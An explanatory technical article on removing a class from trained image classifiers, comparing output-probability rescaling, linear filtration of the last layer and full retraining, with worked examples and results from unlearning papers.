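# Removing a class by reweighting a classifier's output probabilities: what it erases and what it leaves

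## What does it mean to remove a class from a trained classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of categories, or classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it then returns a probability for each class for any new input. Class removal, which most papers call class unlearning, means changing a trained classifier so that it behaves as though one class had never been in its training data. It is a branch of machine unlearning. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) gives the usual formulation of machine unlearning, which is to update a trained model until it behaves as if it had never trained on a chosen part of its dataset, while keeping it useful on the rest. In class removal, that part is every example of one class, called the forgotten class. The other classes are called the retained classes.

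The methods that need the least compute change the classifier's output probabilities, which it computes last. How much of the model such a change can affect depends on the steps that come before those probabilities.

### From an image to a list of probabilities

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include airplane, automobile and truck. When a network classifies one of these images, such as a photograph of a car, its layers turn the pixels step by step into a list of numbers called features, which are the model's internal description of the image. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer trained for *Machine Unlearning* (2020), the list has 256 entries.

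The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. Each class has its own weight vector, as long as the list of features, and one extra number, the bias. To get the logit of class i, the last layer multiplies each feature by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

ℓᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

Here f(x) stands for the features of image x. The bias shifts the logit by the same amount for every image. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a baseline preference for the class.

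A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives an image of a car logits of 5 for automobile, 3 for truck and 1 for ship. The exponentials of these logits are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. So the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

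Many experiments on class removal use ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections that carry signals past some of the layers. The ResNet-18 models in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram, 2025) reach about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 79 percent on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 finer classes. Experiments also often use MNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits, and the harder Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each.

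### Why anyone removes a class

In face recognition, a class can represent one person, who has a personal claim on it that nobody has on a class like "airplane". *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, describes systems in which all the photographs of one individual form one class. If that individual asks for deletion, the classifier should stop working for that class.

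European law provides for such requests. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". One ground is that the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data, according to Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, where the Spanish tax office reprints the article. The right is among the data rights that people exercise most often, according to EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

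*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) simulates a request of this kind in a face-recognition experiment. The training set has 80,000 photographs of 200 people, 400 of each, and one person is picked at random as the class to forget. That class is 0.5% of the data, whereas one class of CIFAR-10 is 10%.

Treating each class as one person is a strong assumption, and Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, object to how much research relies on it. A model that estimates age from a face, for example, sorts people into age bands (eight in Choi and Na's dataset). One person's photographs are a small share of the images in a band, so deleting the whole band would ruin the model for everyone else of that age. If a classifier has only two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling, removing one leaves it nothing to distinguish. Class removal therefore satisfies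 a person's deletion request only when all the data in the class is theirs.

People may remove a class for reasons other than privacy. Zheng and colleagues mention training data that turn out to be outdated or of poor quality, and Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, mention a category that a service's policy prohibits.

### Retraining as the standard

The obvious way to remove a class is to discard the model, delete the class from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The deleted images have no influence on the new model because they were not in its training data. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) therefore count a deletion as correct, or "exact", if it gives the same model that retraining would. Wang and colleagues call retraining the "gold standard" and score their own and other methods by their distance from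 it.

Removing a class from a trained network is much harder, because the class's influence is spread across the network's parameters. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of automobiles, and they affect more than the automobile weight vector. Zheng and colleagues show that a training step tends to raise the bias of the correct class and lower the biases of all the others, so the automobile photographs have also shifted the bias for truck. The same steps adjust the layers that compute the features. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so, as Shrishak points out, one photograph affects every later update.

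Retraining avoids all this but takes more computation. Wang and colleagues trained their models for between 101 and 201 passes through the data, while their removal method takes 10. For a ResNet-18 on small images, either is practical, so researchers can retrain a whole set of models for comparison. The extra computation matters with large models and frequent requests. Shrishak considers retraining the effective way to honour a deletion, but notes that the organisation must still have the training data.

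In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the French data protection authority, CNIL, nevertheless recommends retraining wherever the GDPR applies to the model, the organisation still has the data and the burden is not disproportionate. An organisation may collect several requests and retrain once for all of them, but it normally has one month to answer a request, with a possible extension of two months.

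An older shortcut, called SISA, divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the models whose shards contained the deleted data. It helps little with a classifier already in use, because engineers have to set up the shards before training.

A model retrained without a class has no output for that class, but it still assigns images of it to the remaining classes. Wang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models retrained without automobiles tend to label cars as trucks. A method that imitates retraining therefore has to reproduce this pattern of mistakes as well as avoid the label "automobile". Cai and colleagues doubt that retraining is a sufficient standard when a service exposes its model's features, but most work on class removal takes it as the target.

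### Strong and weak unlearning

An unlearned model can match a retrained model in its weights or in its outputs, and Baumhauer and colleagues defined both kinds of match. Here, D is the full training data, and D′ is the same data without the forgotten class. A is the training procedure, and A′ is its counterpart with one class fewer. An unlearning operation U takes the original model, A(D), and returns a classifier for the retained classes.

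Strong unlearning, which they call simply "unlearning", requires that

U(A(D)) and A′(D′) have the same distribution over models.

Weak unlearning concerns only what comes out. Let h₀ = U(A(D)) be the altered model, h₁ = A′(D′) the retrained one, and X an input drawn at random. The requirement is that

h₀(X) and h₁(X) have the same distribution over logits.

Both definitions use distributions because training is partly random. Training draws batches of examples at random and in random order, and parallel processors may finish in a different sequence each time. Shrishak notes that the same algorithm on the same data can therefore produce different models. Two models retrained without automobiles will have different weights, so there is no single retrained model for U to reproduce. Instead, each possible model should be as likely to come from U as from retraining, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues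 call "exact in distribution".

A definition of removal needs to consider how probable each model is. Baumhauer and colleagues show this with an earlier definition, which required a model that "could have been obtained" without the deleted data. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible models is finite, and guessing could produce any of them without the data. Even the unchanged original model therefore meets the definition. Baumhauer and colleagues suggest adding "with reasonable likelihood".

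An operation that achieves strong unlearning also achieves weak unlearning, since a model's weights determine its outputs. The reverse is not true, as Baumhauer and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose someone trains a new classifier without the class, packages it with the original, and answers every query from the new one. The outputs are those of a retrained model, but the original is still intact in the same file. They conclude that the weak definition is suitable only for parties who act in good faith. They proposed it anyway because researchers understand too little about how neural networks store what they learn to achieve strong unlearning.

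The weak definition is stricter than it looks in one way, because it compares logits. Two models whose logits differ by a constant fail it even though they give identical probabilities. It is looser in another way, because it pools the outputs over all inputs, so two models can match in the pool and still differ on a given photograph. In their experiments, Baumhauer and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing outputs class by class, using 100 models trained on all the data and 100 retrained models.

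Neither definition includes a method for meeting it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues class most unlearning methods for deep networks as heuristic, meaning that they carry no guarantee, so researchers have to test how close they come to meeting either definition.

### Three places to intervene

Researchers use similar language for methods that change quite different parts of a classifier. Baumhauer and colleagues write that their operation "essentially filters the outputs of the original classifier", although it rewrites the last layer. Zheng and colleagues describe changing a bias as suppressing the output probability. Wang and colleagues call their method one of "simple output-space interventions", but it retrains some or all of the network.

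An output filter in the strict sense is a step between the model and its user. The network computes its probabilities as before, then the filter removes the forgotten class and adjusts the rest. The weights don't change, so anyone who switches off the filter, or obtains a copy of the model without it, can recover the forgotten class.

Editing the last layer puts the change into the model's weights. Baumhauer and colleagues multiply the last layer's weights by a correction matrix. The operator can then delete the old weights, which helps where the law may forbid keeping the original model. Other edits are cruder. The "logit mask" in *UnAct* (2026), a deliberately trivial baseline, sets the class's weight vector to zero and its bias to −10,000. Zheng and colleagues only subtract a constant from the bias. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting 15 took accuracy on the forgotten class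 from 93.2 percent to zero. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 95.5 to 96.1 percent, since the model could no longer mistake their images for the forgotten class. None of these edits changes the features the model computes for an image. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) makes the general point that a model can stop predicting a class and still hold features that set the class apart.

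Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can change those features. Wang and colleagues first compute target probabilities for each image of the forgotten class, with zero for that class. They then train the network until its probabilities come close to these targets, while also training on retained images to preserve accuracy on them. This training can change weights at any depth. An early version of their paper described the reweighting as working "without altering its internal representations", although the first variant it listed updated every parameter in the network. A variant in the later version updates only two randomly chosen layers, so the depth of the change can differ between runs.

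## What happens if the class is deleted and the other probabilities are rescaled?

The simplest output filter sets the forgotten class's probability to zero. The other probabilities then add up to less than one, so the filter divides each of them by their sum. Write f for the forgotten class and p(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives to class y on image x. The rescaled probabilities are

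q(y|x) = p(y|x) / (1 − p(f|x)) for every retained class y,

q(f|x) = 0.

The filter needs only the model's output for the given image. It uses no training data or information about which classes resemble each other.

The toy classifier from the previous section gave a car probabilities of 0.867 for automobile, 0.117 for truck and 0.016 for ship. Deleting automobile leaves a total of 0.133, and dividing the other two probabilities by that total gives 0.88 for truck and 0.12 for ship. Leaving out the automobile logit and applying softmax to the other two, 3 and 1, gives the same result, because the sum of exponentials in the original softmax cancels. Working from the logits also avoids a division by zero, which can happen when the model is almost certain of automobile and 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1.

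The crudest edits to the last layer have nearly the same effect on the probabilities as deleting the class and rescaling the rest. The logit mask in *UnAct* sets the class's logit to −10,000, whose exponential a computer rounds to zero. Zheng and colleagues subtracted 15 from the class's bias, which divides the exponential by about 3.3 million. An automobile probability of 0.90 would fall to about three in a million.

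Rescaling keeps the retained classes in the same order. If "automobile" is the deleted class, an image that the original model labelled "truck" keeps its label, while an image it labelled "automobile" gets the model's second choice. Accuracy on the retained classes therefore cannot fall.

### Images of the retained classes

For images of the retained classes, rescaling follows from the definition of conditional probability. Suppose we know for certain that image x does not show an automobile. The probability that it shows a truck is then

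P(truck | x, not automobile) = P(truck and not automobile | x) / P(not automobile | x).

No image belongs to both classes, so the numerator is P(truck | x) and the denominator is 1 − P(automobile | x). Their ratio is the rescaling formula with true probabilities in place of the model's.

The model's probabilities can stand in for the true ones if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each class occurs. In an invented example, a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 images a probability of 0.20 for automobile, 0.60 for truck and 0.20 for ship. About 200 of the images then show automobiles, 600 trucks and 200 ships. Removing the automobiles leaves about 800 images, of which about 75 percent show trucks and 25 percent ships. Rescaling the model's probabilities gives 0.75 for truck and 0.25 for ship, so the model needs no further correction on these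 images.

With unlimited data, an ideal learner retrained without the automobile photographs would arrive at the same probabilities as rescaling. By Bayes' rule, the probability of truck given an image is proportional to the share of trucks in the data multiplied by how likely a photograph of a truck is to look like that image. Deleting the automobile photographs raises the shares of all the other classes by the same factor and does not change what trucks and ships look like, so the ratio of the truck probability to the ship probability stays the same.

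Of all the distributions that give the forgotten class zero probability, the rescaled one is closest to the original as measured by KL divergence. The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is the sum of q(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the classes. For the rescaled distribution, it equals −ln(1 − p(f|x)), where p(f|x) is the original probability of the forgotten class. If that class is automobile, the divergence is about 0.05 for a photograph of a truck with automobile at 0.05, and about 2.30 for a photograph of a car with automobile at 0.90.

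*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), which presents a method for training a network toward the rescaled probabilities, gives another reason to preserve the ratios. They reflect the model's "dark knowledge", a common name for what a network has learned about the wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, a model may give a picture of a truck a small probability of being a ship and an even smaller probability of being a frog, because it has learned that trucks look more like ships. The method therefore trains the network to give the removed class zero probability and to keep the other classes in the same proportions as in the original model's output.

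### Images of the forgotten class

The formula is the same for a photograph of a car, but the numbers that go into it are much less reliable. In an invented example, the original model assigns the photograph probabilities of 0.90 for automobile, 0.05 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.02 for cat. With automobile deleted, the remaining three add up to 0.10, so rescaling multiplies each by ten, giving 0.50 for truck, 0.30 for ship and 0.20 for cat.

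As a conditional probability, the 0.50 estimates the fraction of trucks among non-car images that look just like this car. Hardly any such images exist, so the data provide little evidence for what that fraction should be.

The problem gets worse as the model becomes more certain. Suppose it gives another car automobile 0.9999, truck 0.00006, ship 0.00003 and cat 0.00001. Rescaling multiplies the last three by 10,000, giving truck 0.60, ship 0.30 and cat 0.10. Moving 0.00004 from truck to cat before rescaling would give truck 0.20, ship 0.30 and cat 0.50, and the label would change from "truck" to "cat". A calibration test would be unlikely to detect so small a shift. Among 10,000 images with automobile at 0.9999, a calibrated model would be wrong about roughly one, and CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images of automobiles.

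Training does not determine these ratios either. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a single labelled image is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the model gives automobile 0.90 for a photograph of a car, the loss is 0.105 however it divides the other 0.10, even if cat gets 0.05 and truck 0.02. The model may still give truck more than cat, because it learned from other images what trucks and cats look like, but doing so does not lower the loss on the car photographs.

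Training on cars may even narrow the gap between the truck and cat logits. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of a wrong class y is p(y|x), so a training step pushes down the most likely wrong classes hardest. In the first example, it pushes the truck logit down 2.5 times as hard as the cat logit. The effect is less tidy in a real network because the classes share features. Still, a retrained model never gets this push, because it never trains on cars, and this is one reason to expect it to favour truck more strongly than the rescaled original does.

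An early version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives a definition that doesn't account for these images. The definition requires the forgotten class to have a probability near zero on its own images, and every other class to keep roughly its original probability on all images. These requirements conflict for the car in the first example, because truck, ship and cat would add up to only 0.10 and the remaining 0.90 must be assigned to some class.

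### The red bus and the blue bus

Rescaling divides the 0.90 among the other classes on the assumption that the ratios between them would be the same if automobile had never been an option. Economists and psychologists call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives and use it to study how people choose, for example between brands or means of transport.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made it an axiom in 1959. According to Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, Luce started from the requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available, and derived from it the formula that machine learning calls softmax. In Luce's rule, each option s has a positive value v(s), and a person chooses it with probability

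v(s) / (sum of the values of all available options).

Softmax is this rule with v = exp(ℓ). The ratio of the truck probability to the cat probability is exp(ℓ_truck − ℓ_cat), which does not depend on the automobile logit. A network with fixed weights therefore satisfies the axiom exactly on any given image. Retraining changes the weights and logits, so the ratios may change too.

The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic counterexample to Luce's rule in 1960, and Rodríguez presents a version in which an option disappears. Half of all travellers take the train. The other half take a bus and do not care about its colour, so a quarter take the red bus and a quarter the blue one. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers would presumably take the red bus, and the train and the bus would each carry half the travellers. Luce's rule keeps the ratio of train to red bus at 2 to 1, so it predicts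 that two thirds will take the train.

In the car example, automobile corresponds to the blue bus, truck to the red bus and cat to the train. Rescaling gives 0.45 of automobile's 0.90 to truck, 0.27 to ship and 0.18 to cat, much as Luce's rule puts some of the blue bus's passengers on the train. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier's probabilities already depend on the image. Even before a class is removed, an image of a car gets more probability for truck than for cat, so rescaling takes some account of similarity, though perhaps not enough.

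Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, offer a rule that can handle buses that differ only in colour. A person first chooses an attribute, such as being a bus or being a train, and then chooses among the options that have it. In one example, the bus attribute has a value of 3, the train attribute has a value of 2, and there are three buses. The person takes the train with probability 0.4 and each bus with probability 0.2. If two buses are removed, the person takes the remaining one with probability 0.6. Rescaling the original probabilities would give that bus only one third, which would make the train look like the preferred choice even though the person prefers buses.

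Options can also partly overlap. In another of their examples, one large airline flies to two destinations and two smaller airlines fly to one each. A traveller who likes both destinations equally and does not care about the airline chooses the large one with probability 0.50 and each small one with probability 0.25. If one small airline closes, its whole share goes to the large airline, because it serves the same destination. The large airline rises to 0.75 and the other small airline stays at 0.25. Rescaling would give the large airline 0.67 and the small one 0.33.

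One could apply the attribute rule to the invented car by treating automobile and truck as two options with a single attribute, "road vehicle". All of automobile's probability would then go to truck:

| Class | Original model | Rescaling | Shared attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| ship | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| cat | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Both results are compatible with the original model's output. Choosing between them requires further information about which classes are similar, and it is not obvious where to get that information. Gul and colleagues argue that physical features cannot determine which options count as duplicates, because someone who cares about colour will not treat a red bus and a yellow bus as the same. Likewise, the similarity that matters for a classifier is what a network would learn from the retained classes,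 which may differ from what a person sees in the photographs.

### What retrained models predict

According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, earlier research had "largely overlooked" how a retrained model handles images of the forgotten class. Wang and colleagues found the shift from automobile to truck with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often images of each class receive each label. Their retrained ResNet-18 also labelled a few cars as ships. They attribute the pattern to similarities between the classes in the data, not to the design of the network.

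But counting labels cannot show that rescaling is wrong. The rescaled output for the invented car also ranks truck first, at 0.50, and a confusion matrix would count it as "truck" just as it would an output of 0.95. In their early version, Wang and colleagues used the rescaled probabilities as the target for further training and expected them to preserve the structure of a retrained model's predictions. The labels seemed to support this, since the altered network, like the retrained one, labeled many cars as trucks and a few as ships.

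In an appendix to the current version of the paper, Wang and colleagues compare the original model's rescaled probabilities with those of a retrained model, once with automobile as the forgotten class and once with frog. The two sets differ. Rescaling raises each retained class's probability in proportion to its original value, whereas the retrained model's probabilities are skewed toward particular classes. Wang and colleagues found such a skew for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and conclude that retraining does not produce the assumed proportional rise.

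This does not contradict the argument from Bayes' rule, which describes an ideal learner with unlimited data. A real network trained without photographs of cars has to classify them using what it learned from trucks, ships and cats. The original model was trained on cars and learned to distinguish them from trucks.

Some classes have several close neighbours. When Wang and colleagues used their own method to remove willow tree from a CIFAR-100 network, 25 percent of the reassigned predictions went to palm tree, 17 percent to forest and 14 percent to oak tree. A rule that moved all the removed probability to one class, as in the last column of the table, would not reproduce this spread.

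The mismatch on forgotten images also matters for privacy, because a class membership inference attack (CMIA) uses the score of the class nearest to the forgotten one (truck, in the case of automobile). Wang and colleagues therefore start from the rescaled probabilities and shift them toward the classes most similar to the forgotten one.

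## What can a linear correction to the last layer add?

In 2020, Baumhauer and colleagues proposed linear filtration, which builds a correction matrix into the model's last layer rather than filtering its outputs. The matrix can also change how the model treats images of the forgotten class, so in principle it can do more than delete an output.

### How linear filtration works

The operator first runs some labelled images of every class through the original model and averages the logits class by class. Each class then has a list of mean logits, and the lists, set side by side as columns, form a square matrix A. In an invented example with three classes, A might be:

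| Mean logit for | Automobile images | Truck images | Ship images |
|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| truck | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| ship | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The operator then writes a second matrix, B, with the mean logits that the altered model should have. To make the model forget automobiles, the operator leaves out the automobile row. The columns for truck and ship images keep their other entries, (4, 0) and (0, 4). The operator replaces the column for automobile images with a freely chosen column, z.

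The filter F is the matrix that turns A into B:

F A = B, so F = B A⁻¹.

The filter applies to the logits of every image, not only to the averages. The original logits are W f(x), where W is the matrix of class weight vectors, so the filtered logits are F W f(x). The operator can multiply F and W once, store the product as the new last layer and delete W. If the last layer has biases, F multiplies them too.

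Nearly all the computation goes into the predictions needed for A. To forget several classes at once, the operator replaces several columns of B.

Baumhauer and colleagues tried four choices of z:

- The naive choice keeps the old column without its automobile entry, which gives (2, 0). F then simply deletes the automobile logit.
- The normalising choice, which they recommend, adds one number to every entry of the naive column, so that its mean equals the mean of the other columns of B. Here the naive column has a mean of 1 and the others have a mean of 2, so z is (3, 1).
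- The random choice draws each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The zero choice sets every entry to 0.

The reasoning behind normalisation is that the pattern in the naive column records how the model would naturally misclassify a car, but that the values are too low overall. For the example, the normalising filter is

new truck logit = ⅓ · automobile + ⅚ · truck

new ship logit = ⅓ · automobile − ⅙ · truck + ship.

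The toy classifier from the earlier sections gave a car logits of 5 for automobile, 3 for truck and 1 for ship. The four choices turn them into these outputs, each listed with truck first and ship second:

| Choice | z | New logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | 2, 0 | 3, 1 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| normalising | 3, 1 | 4.17, 2.17 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| random (one possible draw) | −0.5, 1.2 | 0.08, 2.40 | 0.09, 0.91 |
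| zero | 0, 0 | 0.67, 1 | 0.42, 0.58 |

The random and zero choices change the label from "truck" to "ship". The normalising choice raises both logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Why normalisation does not change the probabilities

The same thing happens for any image and any number of classes. Write π(ℓ) for the logits ℓ without the forgotten class's entry, and a₀ for the forgotten class's column of A. B differs from the naive target only in its first column, and the difference there is z − π(a₀). Multiplying by A⁻¹ gives

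F ℓ = π(ℓ) + (r · ℓ) (z − π(a₀)),

where r is the first row of A⁻¹. The product r · ℓ is a single number that measures how much of the forgotten class's typical pattern the logits contain. It equals 1 for the mean logits of the forgotten class and 0 for those of any retained class. For the toy car it is 5/3 − 3/6, or about 1.17.

Normalisation adds the same number, c, to every entry of the naive column, so every entry of z − π(a₀) is c. The filter therefore adds c (r · ℓ) to every retained logit. This amount varies between images but is the same for every class within an image, so softmax cancels it and the probabilities are exactly those that rescaling gives.

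The published results agree with this calculation. Baumhauer and colleagues removed the class airplane from small CIFAR-10 networks and found that normalisation changed none of the naive filter's labels. Both filters had an accuracy of 69.2 percent and an average loss of 0.88. The random choice changed the labels of 48.8 percent of the airplane images and lowered accuracy to 64.8 percent, while the zero choice changed 45.4 percent and lowered accuracy to 65.7 percent.

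Normalisation can therefore make a difference only to someone who sees the raw logits, not to a user who receives labels or probabilities.

### Tests on the raw logits

Weak unlearning is defined in terms of logits, so Baumhauer and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell a filtered model's logits from a retrained model's. They filtered their 100 original models, recorded the logits of the filtered models and the 100 retrained models on the test images, and labelled the logits "seen" or "not seen".

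A separate classifier, which played the part of an attacker, learned to predict this label from the logits of one image at a time. It trained on the outputs of 70 models of each kind and took its test on the remaining 30 of each. Baumhauer and colleagues trained one such attacker for each class of image and reported its advantage:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − ½).

An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. A low value suggests similarity but doesn't prove it, since a better attacker might find a difference this one missed. The experiments therefore used three standard methods: nearest neighbours, random forests and AdaBoost.

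The CIFAR-10 networks had two convolutional layers and 256 features. The MNIST networks, which had to forget the digit zero, had one hidden layer of 50 units. The third dataset, AT&T Faces, has ten photographs of each of 40 people, and residual networks had to forget four of the people. On images of the forgotten classes, the attackers had these advantages:

| Dataset | Filter | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | AdaBoost |
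|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | naive | 0.609 | 0.457 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-10 | normalising | 0.146 | 0.110 | 0.093 |
| MNIST | naive | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.641 |
| MNIST | normalising | 0.327 | 0.362 | 0.438 |
| AT&T Faces | naive | 0.467 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| AT&T Faces | normalising | 0.381 | 0.454 | 0.462 |

On CIFAR-10, normalisation cut the nearest-neighbour attacker's accuracy from about 80 percent to 57 percent. The improvement was smaller on MNIST and slight on the faces, where the attacker's accuracy was still 69 percent. Faces are closest to a real deletion request, so this weak result counts against the method. The random and zero choices did not help on CIFAR-10, with nearest-neighbour advantages of 0.634 and 0.642.

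The filter needs few images. Estimating A from ten images per class gave a nearest-neighbour advantage of 0.193 on CIFAR-10. Using 100 per class gave 0.156, close to the 0.146 from the full test set.

Normalisation made results slightly worse on images of the retained classes, where the same advantage rose from 0.115 to 0.148. Judging by the formula, this is probably because r · ℓ is zero for the average truck image but not for every individual one, so the filter also shifts the logits of trucks a little.

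A second measure gave similar results. Baumhauer and colleagues projected the logits onto 1,000 random directions and averaged the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For airplanes, normalisation reduced the average from 0.115 to 0.038. Two independent batches of retrained models differed by only 0.015, so the filtered models were still distinguishable from retrained ones. For the digit zero, the average fell from 0.184 to 0.1, compared with 0.017 between retrained batches.

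The 2022 journal version of the paper adds a comparison with a more computationally intensive correction, which keeps the features fixed and trains a new last layer on the retained classes. This correction did much worse on CIFAR-10, with a nearest-neighbour advantage of 0.951 on airplanes. The advantage on the other classes was almost the same, 0.949, so the attacker had probably detected a general change in the logits rather than a trace specific to airplanes.

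Baumhauer and colleagues also tried model inversion, an attack that adjusts the pixels of an input until the model responds strongly to a chosen class. On a toy network trained on four faces, the attack produced a recognisable picture of each person. The naive filter barely affected the picture of the forgotten person, whereas normalisation badly distorted it and left the other three almost unchanged. The two filters give identical probabilities, so the attack presumably used the logits. Baumhauer and colleagues treat the pictures as suggestive and note that such an attack exposes a correlation between inputs and outputs, which is not necessarily a breach of privacy.

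### Why deleted logits leave a trace

The usual way of training a classifier explains how the remaining logits can give away the deleted one. For a single image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class i is pᵢ − 1 if i is the correct class and pᵢ otherwise. The probabilities sum to one, so the slopes sum to zero. To get the slope for a class's weight vector, one multiplies the slope for its logit by the features f(x). These vectors therefore sum to zero as well:

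Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) f(x) = 0,

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A step of gradient descent moves the individual weight vectors but leaves their sum, S, where it was.

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay does act on the sum. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, plain gradient descent gives

S after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × S at the start,

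which tends to zero. The biases follow the same rule if the decay applies to them. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, prove that the sum of the weight vectors shrinks exponentially under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient descent on small batches. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds this up.

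The decay is fast enough to matter in practice. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025), a retitled version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, trained its ResNet-18 models with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128 images. With these settings, the sum of the weight vectors should fall below a thousandth of its starting size within the first 40 passes through CIFAR-10.

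*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) derives the same sum in a different way. It studies a simplified model in which the features can take any values during training. At the optimum, all biases are equal, and the weight vectors have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles and sum to zero.

If the weight vectors and the biases both sum to zero, so do the logits of every image. The forgotten class's logit is then minus the sum of the others:

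ℓ_f = − Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the retained classes.

Suppose a ten-class network's logits always sum to zero, and it gives a car an automobile logit of 9. The other nine logits then sum to −9. Someone who receives those nine after a naive deletion can add them up, reverse the sign to recover the 9, and then compute all ten original probabilities. A retrained model's nine logits sum to about zero on the same car, so the sum is enough to tell the two models apart. The deleted automobile weight vector can be recovered in the same way, because it equals minus the sum of the nine vectors that remain in the file.

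This also explains why the values in the naive column are too low. A high automobile logit lowers the other logits, and deleting it does not raise them again.

### What normalisation does to the trace

When the logits sum to zero, so does every column of A. A then has no inverse, so the formula for F fails. The operator can instead use a pseudo-inverse, which undoes A as far as possible. As long as A has no other redundancy, the filter still adds the same number to all of an image's retained logits, so the probabilities still equal those of rescaling. However, the filter may no longer map the forgotten class's mean logits exactly to z.

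In an idealised symmetric case, the size of that number is easy to work out. Suppose that there are k classes and that, on average, each class's images get one high logit for their own class and equal low logits for all the others, with a gap of α between them. Then c = α / (k − 1) and r · ℓ = ℓ_f / α, so the filter adds

ℓ_f / (k − 1)

to each retained logit. For the car with an automobile logit of 9, it adds 1 to each of the nine others. Their sum rises from −9 to zero, as in a retrained model, and the trace disappears.

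Real classes are not symmetric, since cars resemble trucks more than cats, so normalisation would bring the sum of the retained logits close to zero but not exactly to zero. A simpler edit makes the sum exactly zero on every image. The operator can subtract the average of the retained weight vectors from each of them, and do the same with the biases. The probabilities again match those from rescaling, and the operator doesn't need to estimate A.

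Baumhauer and colleagues do not name their optimiser or weight decay, so it is uncertain how much of the leak in the 2020 experiments came from this sum. Zhao and colleagues showed that the optimiser matters by training a nine-layer residual network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They measured the squared length of the summed weight vectors, divided by the number of classes. At the end of training, this value was about 0.0002 with SGD but 5.33 with AdamW, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. With AdamW the value had grown during training, so the remaining logits may not reveal the deleted one so directly.

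Without weight decay, the sum of the weight vectors should stay at its starting value, which is usually small but not zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that rounding can change this sum. Late in training, the correct logit may exceed the others by more than about 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, the slope for the correct class then rounds to exactly zero, while the slopes for the other classes keep tiny positive values. The slopes no longer cancel, so the sum begins to drift.

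### Small networks and large ones disagree

Normalisation and plain rescaling give the same probabilities, so the 2020 results for normalisation also apply to rescaling. Baumhauer and colleagues plotted the mean and spread, over 100 models, of the probabilities that their small CIFAR-10 networks gave to airplane images after normalisation. They found that the bars "line up nicely" with those of the retrained models.

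The low attacker advantage of 0.146 also suggests that rescaled probabilities in these networks were already hard to tell from retrained ones. Anyone who has the logits can compute the probabilities, so the best attack on the probabilities cannot beat the best attack on the normalised logits. This inference assumes that 0.146 is near the best advantage an attacker could achieve.

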